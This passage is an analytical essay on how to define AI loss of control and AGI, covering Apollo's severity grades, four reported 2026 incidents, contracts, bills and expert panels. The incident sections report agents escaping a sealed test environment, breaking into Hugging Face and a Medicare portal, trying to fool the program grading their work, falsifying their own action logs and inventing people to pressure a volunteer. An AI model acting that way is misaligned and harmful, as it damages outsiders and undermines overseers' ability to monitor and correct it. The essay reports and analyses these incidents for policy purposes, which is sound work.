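### Apollo's three grades

Stix and colleagues propose grades instead of a single threshold. They rate an incident on its severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and its persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

| Grade | What it covers | Approximate cost |
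|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain | Under $1.4 billion |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | $1.4 billion or more |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction | $550 trillion, for illustration |

The lower boundary comes from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national event if it caused losses of at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted this for inflation. They then reviewed 130 works for scenarios to place on the scale. They found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four definitions of loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate a cost.

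They convert the cost into a score out of 100 with the formula

score = 100 × log(cost in dollars) / log(550 trillion)

so each tenfold increase adds about 7 points. An incident that costs $1 million scores 41, and the $1.4 billion boundary is at 62.

Severity and persistence are worth separating. A computer worm that nobody can stop might do little damage for many years, while a failed power grid could do enormous damage in a day. But Stix and colleagues could not find separate figures for persistence, so they used the same cost estimate for both. All twelve scenarios therefore lie on a single diagonal line, and a worm and a power cut that cost the same would appear at the same point.

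None of the twelve scenarios is a Deviation, the lowest grade, because even the least expensive would cost about $30 billion. Yet Deviation matters most for incidents that have already happened. It includes everything from a chatbot that ignores an instruction to a break-in that costs a billion dollars. Stix and colleagues say their boundaries are not exact, and Deviation probably needs subdividing.

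### What a judge should record

A judge can postpone choosing a definition by recording the facts on which the definitions disagree:

- **Who lost control?** It may be the developer, the firm running the system, or a third party whose computers the system entered.
- **Over what?** People may lose control of the AI itself or, in the wider sense that Chin and colleagues use, of something else that they care about.
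- **For how long?** The period should start when people could no longer direct or restrict the system, even if they noticed only later.
- **With what harm?** This includes harm to outsiders, who often know least about the incident.
- **Could they regain control, and at what cost?** Switching off the system may not repair what it has already done.

The answers to the first two questions alone can satisfy the EU's wording. The safety report also requires the answer to the last question, and Apollo's grades depend mostly on the harm and how hard it was to stop.

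### Four incidents in 2026

The largest incident began when OpenAI tested AI agents' hacking skills in an environment it had meant to seal off from the internet. Agents got online on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI, an unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity and GPT-5.6 Sol for some. The agents obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories.

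METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that marked their work. They seem to have joined the attack mainly to learn how that program worked.

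OpenAI had several chances to act sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert and decided they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July, they discovered that agents had taken over a shared service, took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

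OpenAI failed to direct or restrict the agents, and its correction of 5 July lasted about three days. It could still stop them, although the ability to stop agents is of little use to people who don't know they need to. OpenAI began containing the agents on 20 July, had shut down its work with that family of research models by 23 July, and found and shut down one more copy on 29 July.

The Medicare incident was smaller. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information, but the agent got in anyway. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, it reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called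 the impact "relatively minor".

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models entered the systems of three organisations during tests. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets on computers without internet access, but the computers were online. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database and extracted credentials. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.

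AISI, the UK's testing institute, also had an incident while testing seven models on hacking exercises. Its *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorized actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused.

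| Incident | Who lost control, and over what | How long | Harm | Regained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI, over its agents and part of its research systems; Hugging Face, over part of its production systems | At least 12 days, from 8 to 20 July | Credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories taken | Yes, though OpenAI had to rebuild some of its systems |
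| Medicare portal | OpenAI, over one agent; the Australian government, over non-public files | Apparently one short episode | Non-public statistics and file names seen | Yes, with no sign of continuing access |
| Anthropic's tests | Anthropic and its testing partner, over where the models went; three organisations, over parts of their systems | Six runs, the earliest in April | Credentials and several hundred rows of data exposed; malicious code run on 15 systems | Yes, Anthropic stopped all such tests on 23 July |
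| AISI's tests | AISI, over what its agents did to outsiders | Up to four days, from 25 to 28 July | None known | Yes, about an hour after the alert |

All four incidents plausibly meet the EU's wording, because people could not reliably direct the models. The AISI incident is the most debatable, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and had not told the agents to leave strangers alone. None of the four meets the safety report's 2026 definition, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly.

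The incidents all appear to be Deviations on Apollo's scale, although nobody has published a total for the damage. In October, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day searching its records for similar incidents. At that rate, the search would take more than seven years to cost $1.4 billion.

The incidents also support keeping the AGI label separate from loss of control. They involved GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and some unreleased research models, and they came before September's claims that AGI had arrived. Hassabis presumably would not count any of these models as AGI. If a brief, local loss of control were enough, the agent that got into the Medicare portal would have qualified as AGI in June, whereas requiring a lasting loss would exclude all of these models, however capable they were.

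### How long people took to find out

| Incident | When it happened | When the organisation responsible found out | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July, a week after the attack ended | 20 July |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August, about 8 weeks later | 10 September, 4 weeks after that |
| Anthropic's tests | April onwards | 23 to 24 July, at least 12 weeks after the earliest | 27 July, though it could reach only two of the three |
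| AISI's tests | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | Before it published its report |

Hugging Face had already found the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July. It knew that an AI agent was responsible but not whose model the agent used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI linked the intrusion to its model only after a separate alert about its own systems.

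In the Medicare case, 12 weeks passed between the access and OpenAI's warning. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from documents that the Australian government released in November. OpenAI emailed an address for public tip-offs, where the message went unnoticed for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but should have told the people affected much sooner. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

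These delays are a serious problem for any criterion that depends on someone observing a loss of control. A judge applying such a criterion to the Medicare agent in July would have found nothing wrong, though the agent had entered the portal weeks earlier. The judge could have corrected the finding in September, but any decision made in the meantime, such as releasing the model, would have rested on the wrong answer.

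By this criterion, a developer that kept no records, or never read them, would also appear to have better control of its models than one that checked. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and the two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything. OpenAI found the Medicare incident in a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. That review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), and by October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

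Outsiders may not know that control has been lost, even when the developer does. OpenAI agents took over a German wiki earlier in 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published a story about it. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks. OpenAI has since filed a report with EU regulators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026).

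Better monitoring can shorten the delay. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes Kwon as saying that OpenAI now watches its models in real time during tests, and that this let it alert the government of New South Wales to a later hack within 48 hours. AISI stopped the agents about an hour after its alert, but some had been misbehaving for days before then.

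Monitoring also depends on records that the agents may try to alter. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had researched how to falsify the logs of their own actions, and that about 7% of the logs it evaluated contained small falsifications. A system better at falsifying logs could delay detection considerably longer. Observed losses of control are therefore useful for learning how control fails, but a regulator who needs advance warning has to rely on tests of ability and inspections of the controls.

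### Faulty tests or capable systems

Anthropic mostly blames the tests. Because of a misunderstanding, neither Anthropic nor its testing partner, Irregular, knew that the computers were online, and the prompt told Claude that they were offline. When Claude came across real companies, it usually took them for part of the exercise. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It also says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour.

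The other incidents support this view. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what its models could do, and given many agents impossible tasks. AISI had also disabled safeguards, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task.

But faulty tests cannot explain everything. OpenAI's environment was supposed to be sealed, and the agents got out by finding previously unknown flaws. The Medicare agent was working on an ordinary research question and met an ordinary refusal. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, but never stopped. AISI says that the mistake in its prompts "does not fully explain" what happened, because some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

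AISI's figures also allow a rough comparison between models that faced the same two exercises:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 |

If the choice of model made no difference, we would expect three or four such runs in each row. The model seems to have mattered a good deal, even allowing for two flaws in the comparison. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind, and the faulty prompts may have affected some models more than others.

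An incident needs both a way out, such as an open internet connection, and an agent able to exploit it, so set-up and ability are not really competing explanations. AISI says it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. The same set-up became dangerous because the models had changed. If this is typical, developers who repair their tests will prevent some incidents, but they will have less room for error as their models improve.

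The agents' propensities also mattered. OpenAI had trained its research model to be highly persistent. In Anthropic's third incident, an unreleased model newer than Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged by this but warns against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs.

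Most of this evidence comes from organisations with a stake in the explanation. A developer may find it easier to admit that a test was badly configured than that its model misbehaved. METR's investigation provides a partial check. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and read over a thousand of the agents' logs with help from AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where its report notes otherwise. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

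Stix and colleagues would focus on the set-up because people understand it better than they understand models' abilities and propensities. They advise developers to look at where a system will work, what it can reach and what it is allowed to do. This advice is good for preventing incidents but less helpful for classifying a system, because the set-up changes from firm to firm, and a single incident is a poor measure of the abilities and propensities that stay with the model.

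### Losing control without an incident

In all four incidents, particular agents did something that the people responsible for them did not want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control without any such incident. Firms and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI becomes better and cheaper in these roles, each organisation has a reason to replace people, who then lose the influence that came from being needed. Losses in one area make losses in another more likely, since people with less money usually have less political influence. The paper argues that this could end in an existential catastrophe without a hostile AI or any single dramatic advance.

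Loss of control might begin in small companies where the owner can't switch off the invoice agent because nobody left there knows how to pay the suppliers. If a whole country's banks, supermarkets and tax offices were in the same position, people would find it extremely hard to change course, even with perfectly obedient AIs.

A judge would struggle to record this as a loss of control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that no single agent causes it and no single event defines it, so there is no date to start counting from. The safety report's definition would probably not cover it. Regaining control might be extremely difficult, but each system would still have an owner who could direct it, so it would not be outside anyone's control. Carlsmith excludes power that people hand over voluntarily, and Stix and colleagues leave disempowerment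 out of their grades because it is so uncertain. Chin and colleagues' definition does cover it, because people could no longer reliably achieve their goals.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this account and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. This is a large assumption, because the losses could interrupt that progress. Firms that replaced their workers might run short of customers, and millions of unemployed voters could elect a government that taxed or restricted AI. But firms can sell to one another and to the rich, and a government may hesitate to slow down if it fears that a rival country won't.

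People with obedient AI advisers might well see the danger coming, but that would not be enough to prevent it. Every firm could know that everybody would be better off if all firms kept their human staff, and each could still gain by replacing its own. Firms or countries would need an agreement that they could enforce. Kulveit and his co-authors call for international coordination and regulation. They also call for more research and data, which is fair, since their case rests mainly on argument so far.

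Gradual disempowerment would not help identify AGI, since it could happen with many limited systems. Officials could still watch for it by tracking how much of people's income comes from work, how often courts and elected bodies overturn decisions made with AI, and how many people AI still depends on, as Cotra suggests. They could also rehearse taking back control, for example by having a tax office work without AI for a week and recording what goes wrong. If the office coped one year but could not three years later, its staff would have lost some control in between, even if the AI had always followed instructions.

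## Putting the decision in a contract, a law or the hands of experts

A tax office doesn't need to ask whether its AI is AGI to practise working without it, but two companies whose contract mentions AGI can't avoid the question. OpenAI and Microsoft had such a contract for almost seven years.

### The OpenAI and Microsoft agreement

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license it some "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once AGI was achieved (Willison, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, 2026). The 36-page contract became public as an exhibit in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically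 valuable work", which is almost word for word the definition in OpenAI's charter. A judge would have had to settle what the charter leaves open, such as what counts as "most" work.

A later agreement, from 2023, reportedly added a financial test. The companies did not publish it, but the news site The Information saw documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Willison quotes its report as saying that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the older test of outperforming people at work, so a system may have had to pass both.

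The profit test made commercial sense, because Microsoft would not lose its rights until OpenAI's systems could generate enough profit to pay it everything it was owed. But the test works badly as a definition of AGI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, which nobody calls AGI. The test also required only the ability to generate the profits, so a judge would have had to forecast OpenAI's prices, costs and competition for years ahead. If a rival gave away an equally good system, OpenAI's might have stopped qualifying without having changed.

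The companies changed the procedure in October 2025. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) both published, OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent panel of experts would verify the declaration. A good deal depended on the outcome:

- Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI.
- OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
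- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
- If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI itself before OpenAI declared AGI, a limit on computing power would apply.

The panel was an improvement, since OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. But under the published terms, the panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, so it could reject a premature claim but could do nothing if OpenAI withheld a declaration. The terms also did not name the experts, set them a deadline or define AGI. In February 2026, the two companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition was unchanged, but again did not disclose it (OpenAI, 2026). Outsiders could not tell whether the experts would judge a system's skill at work, its profits or both.

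Two months later the companies amended the agreement again. The payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed cap, according to the terms published by OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026). Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement never mentions AGI, but Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer exists, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. That seems the natural reading. Greg Brockman spoke of an "AGI era" that September, but by then the payments did not depend on whether AGI had arrived. Until they end, an accountant can work out what OpenAI owes from its revenue, the agreed percentage and how much of the cap remains.

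Removing the clause was probably the best solution for two companies that mainly wanted to know how long they would be paid or have access to a product. AGI may still matter in another of OpenAI's contracts. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that $35 billion of Amazon's planned investment could depend on OpenAI either going public or reaching an AGI milestone, though the terms were still under negotiation. GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* later reported from the official filings that an unnamed milestone would oblige Amazon to buy its remaining shares within five business days. The definition is blacked out, so the milestone may or may not concern AGI.

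### What the laws and bills would have a judge find

Companies can renegotiate an awkward contract clause, but people who might go to prison under a law need to know in advance what it covers. Two American proposals define superintelligence. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers submit their largest systems to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar a year later, summarises a bill that would ban building superintelligence.

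California and the European Union have AI laws in force, and neither law mentions superintelligence. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models.

| Text | Term | Operative words | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | Artificial superintelligence | Works alone for "long stretches of time"; can "match or exceed" people "across most domains or tasks"; might alter itself in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control" | Bill |
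| Risk Evaluation Act | Loss-of-control scenario | Any of seven kinds of behaviour, such as when a system "deviates from rules" or "operates beyond the scope intended" | Bill |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Artificial superintelligence | Can "match or exceed" people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or can "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity" | Announced in September 2026 |
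| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Includes "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI model | Has "significant generality" and can do "a wide range of distinct tasks" | Duties in force since August 2025 |

Neither chamber of Congress has passed the Risk Evaluation Act, according to The Lobby News' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The ban is at an earlier stage. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* called it "forthcoming" on 3 September, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that nobody had yet released the full text.

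Both American definitions set the bar for superintelligence at matching people, which is roughly what most researchers mean by AGI. Bostrom's definition requires a system to be far better than people in practically every field. The Risk Evaluation Act also requires that a system be able to work alone for a long time and that it meet a condition about control. The control condition is very weak because it contains both "potentially" and "could plausibly" in the same clause. A lawyer could argue that any capable system with permission to edit its own code meets it, including one that has always stopped when told.

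This vagueness would do limited harm in the Risk Evaluation Act because no penalty depends on whether a system counts as "artificial superintelligence". The duties apply to anyone who trains a system with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a developer who refuses to take part in the Act's programme would pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would use the term mainly when advising Congress, for example on whether to nationalise the technology if superintelligence seems likely.

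The Sanders and Casar bill would attach much heavier consequences to the definition of superintelligence. A person who broke the ban could get up to 20 years in prison, a company could be dissolved, and a new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Yet a system would need to meet only one of two conditions to qualify. The first is matching people across "a broad range" of tasks, which language models arguably already do. Lawyers could reasonably argue either way about a chatbot with abilities as uneven as GPT-5's, though the full bill may be more precise than the summary. The second condition, the ability to disempower humanity, is much closer to what the sponsors fear, but nobody can test it directly.

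Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from Sanders' office that the ban would also cover systems with dangerous abilities "like subverting shutdown commands". According to the summary, the new agency would have developers remove such abilities. A developer would want to know which account is correct, since building such a system would lead to prison under the ban but only to a repair under the summary.

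The Risk Evaluation Act defines loss of control very broadly. Any one of the seven kinds of behaviour is enough, and only the last mentions harm. The definition also covers every AI system, however small, so a chatbot that writes 120 words when its user asked for 100 has produced a loss-of-control scenario. All four incidents of 2026 would also qualify. The programme is supposed to estimate how likely such scenarios are, and if it applied the definition literally, its estimate for every system would be close to 100%.

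California's SB 53 goes to the other extreme by requiring death or injury. None of the four incidents is known to have hurt anyone, so none would meet that requirement, although all four plausibly meet the definition in the EU's Code of Practice. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to bring that out and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The falsified logs in the Hugging Face incident might qualify. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. The deadline is useful, but it doesn't shorten the weeks or months before a developer discovers the incident.

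### A superintelligence accord with no superintelligence in it

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The accord does not define superintelligence. The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* reports that the accord uses the term only in its title.

The signatories promise to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, to have an internal team and an outside auditor check the safeguards, and to put a committee of independent directors in charge of the process. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the controls should also keep models from hacking or getting into other systems in unintended ways. A company can do all this without deciding whether it has built a superintelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution"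 crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that it is not legally enforceable.

An order that Trump signed on the same day may cause more confusion than the accord. It requires the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official usage. If officials follow it consistently, government documents will apply the new term even to a spam filter. Congress could still define "superintelligence" differently in a statute, as both bills would. According to the accord, its steps may one day become law, and whoever drafts that law would have to specify which systems it covers.

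### Counting computing power

The Risk Evaluation Act, SB 53 and the AI Act all avoid some of these difficulties by counting the computing operations used to train a model. An operation is one simple piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. For a typical language model, the number is roughly

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and the tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

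In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on how to recognise a general-purpose model. As a rule of thumb, a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can produce text or speech, or turn a written description into images or video. Under the guidelines, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if it exceeds this threshold, because it does one narrow job. Above 10²⁵ operations, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" and adds further duties, though the provider can contest the presumption.

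The model with 6 × 10²⁴ operations would therefore be general-purpose under European law if it wrote text, but the law would not presume it to be a systemic risk. It would fall below the 10²⁶ threshold in California and in the Senate bill. These classifications are consistent because the three measures have different purposes, and none is meant to identify AGI.

Counting operations is especially useful because a developer can do it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. The count doesn't depend on which test or harness an examiner uses, and a model cannot lower it by recognising a test and holding back. Very large training runs are also fairly hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity.

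Computing power is only a rough guide to ability, however, and it gets rougher with time. If better methods halve the operations needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, well below the California threshold. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, or get more out of a finished model without adding to its training count, by letting it reason for longer or giving it a better harness.

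The amount of computing power used to train a model also doesn't measure human control over it. The figure is the same for every copy of the model, whatever each copy has access to, and it would miss a computer worm. Computing power is a sensible way to decide which developers an inspector should visit first, but the inspector still has to look at what their models do.

### Banning superintelligence before anyone can recognise it

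In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They want to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which they describe as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. They would allow development only once there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes these conditions in a draft bill on data centres.

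The statement uses capability to identify what to ban and control to decide when to allow it. This division is sensible because a superintelligence that can be controlled still counts as a superintelligence. But the ban is hard to enforce as written, because it has to apply during training, when developers may not know how capable the system will be. The statement is a short public appeal and does not include a way to determine this.

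The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for many years, proposed a way round this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Its draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a facility that inspectors could monitor. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so somebody could still break the rules with a hidden cluster of 16, but it would take about two years at full speed to reach the limit.

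Inspectors under MIRI's draft treaty would never have to recognise a superintelligence, and nobody could delay them by arguing about definitions. But the treaty would also ban many AI systems that are nowhere near superintelligent. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, 20 times the limit, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave that model 27 points out of 100. People who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone may accept such a broad ban, but those who think it is decades away will not. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training, because good enough methods might allow a superintelligence to be trained within the limit. Officials would then have to judge which research counts, which would bring back some of the arguments that the limit was meant to avoid.

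### Asking the experts

People drafting a rule can let experts decide whether a system qualifies, as OpenAI and Microsoft did in 2025, instead of writing a definition into the rule. Experts can weigh evidence that the drafters did not foresee, but their answers depend heavily on what they are asked.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) showed in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that experts' forecasts depend heavily on how the question is framed. In 2023 their organisation, AI Impacts, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Some forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

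The order of these dates makes little sense. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should already be able to do all or nearly all occupations. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the 69-year gap, but the wording of the questions and the lead-up to them probably explain it. Before forecasting full automation, the people in the occupations group considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, and named the one they expected to be automated last. It is easier to doubt that a machine could replace a surgeon than to doubt an abstract claim about tasks. Slow adoption should not explain the gap, because both questions asked what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. One group is also unlikely to have known more about AI, because both were drawn from the same pool of researchers.

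A panel judging an existing system has more evidence than a forecaster, but the wording of the question could sway it too. The experts may say yes if the contract's test is whether the system outperforms people at most economically valuable tasks, but no if "tasks" is replaced with "occupations".

The Forecasting Research Institute makes experts' opinion part of the definition. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it asked its panel for the chance that most panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. AGI here means AI that is better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was 80%, and the experts' median date, if it happens, was 2050. The older survey's date of 2047 is for a different event, because its question included physical tasks.

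With this kind of definition, counting votes can always settle the question. The weakness is that the result depends on who is on the panel as well as on the machine. If more sceptical people replaced half the members, the panel could declare AGI several years later.

Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, instead publishes lists of concrete feats. For its harder question on general AI, a single system has to do all of the following:

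- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges who are trying to catch it out cannot tell it from a person;
- assemble a complicated model car from the instructions;
- average at least 90% on a wide-ranging set of exam questions, with no subject below 75%;
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

Two strangers could usually agree on whether a system had done these things. But the list is rather arbitrary. The car needs robot hands, though most definitions of AGI leave out physical skill, so a system could do every office job in the world and still fail. A system might also do all four and still forget what its user said yesterday. Lists like this also go out of date quickly. Metaculus's easier question refers to the Loebner Prize, a conversation contest that has stopped running, so whoever settles the question has to imagine what its judges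 would have decided.

A contract or law that relies on a panel could combine the better parts of these methods. The parties would write the question and choose the tasks before seeing any results, and the experts would decide only what remained in doubt. Adding experts helps if the doubt is about the facts. If seven people each have a 70% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right about 87% of the time. But a larger panel doesn't help if the question is ambiguous. If four of the seven think "most work" includes manual labour and three think it doesn't, the outcome reflects how the parties picked the panel more than anything about the system.

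### What happens during a year-long review

A careful panel needs time to collect evidence, run tests and hear objections. Meanwhile, developers go on releasing systems. Suppose the time horizon of the best systems doubles every four months. By the end of a review that takes m months, the newest system's horizon will be longer than that of the system under review by a factor of

2^(m/4)

If the panel starts with a system whose 50% horizon is 12 hours, the formula gives these results:

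| Length of review | Growth in horizon | Horizon of the newest system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 14 hours |
| 4 months | 2 times | 24 hours |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 34 hours |
| 12 months | 8 times | 96 hours |

After a year, the panel rules on a system that can do a day and a half of skilled work, while newer systems can do 12 working days' worth. If horizons doubled every seven months instead, they would still more than triple in that year. The panel would also struggle to measure the newest systems, since METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

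The delay matters less if the panel finds that the system is AGI, because its successors will almost certainly be at least as capable and the verdict should hold for them too. A finding that the system is not AGI becomes outdated much faster, because it is very weak evidence about a successor with eight times the horizon. Slow reviews therefore tend to favour whoever gains from a negative finding, which under the October 2025 terms would have been Microsoft.

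Laws have the same difficulty. Under the U.S. Senate bill, the Secretary of Energy would have 360 days to recommend a permanent oversight system, which is nearly long enough for the full factor of eight. The Secretary could also propose a better definition of an advanced AI system than the 10²⁶ threshold, but Congress would have to approve it in a separate resolution before it took effect. Elected representatives should arguably make the final decision on whom a law covers, but they rarely act within four months.

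A panel could instead give a provisional answer within a few weeks, based on existing test results, and correct it later if the full review led to a different one. It should also name the exact version and harness it judged and put an expiry date on any finding that a system falls short. If the parties can accept successors with horizons up to 1.5 times as long as those of the system judged, and horizons double every four months, the finding should expire after about ten weeks.

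## Judging GPT-6 Astra by each criterion

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. A panel giving a provisional answer about it within a few weeks would have had dozens of test results, but no formal claim from OpenAI to check them against.

### What OpenAI claimed

The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores on dozens of tests but contains no claim that the model is AGI, as Business Standard noted. At a press briefing, Greg Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). TNW's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) relays a Washington Post report in which he was firmer, telling reporters that Astra qualifies as AGI.

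When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) quotes this answer from The New Stack in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. According to Information Age, Sam Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast.

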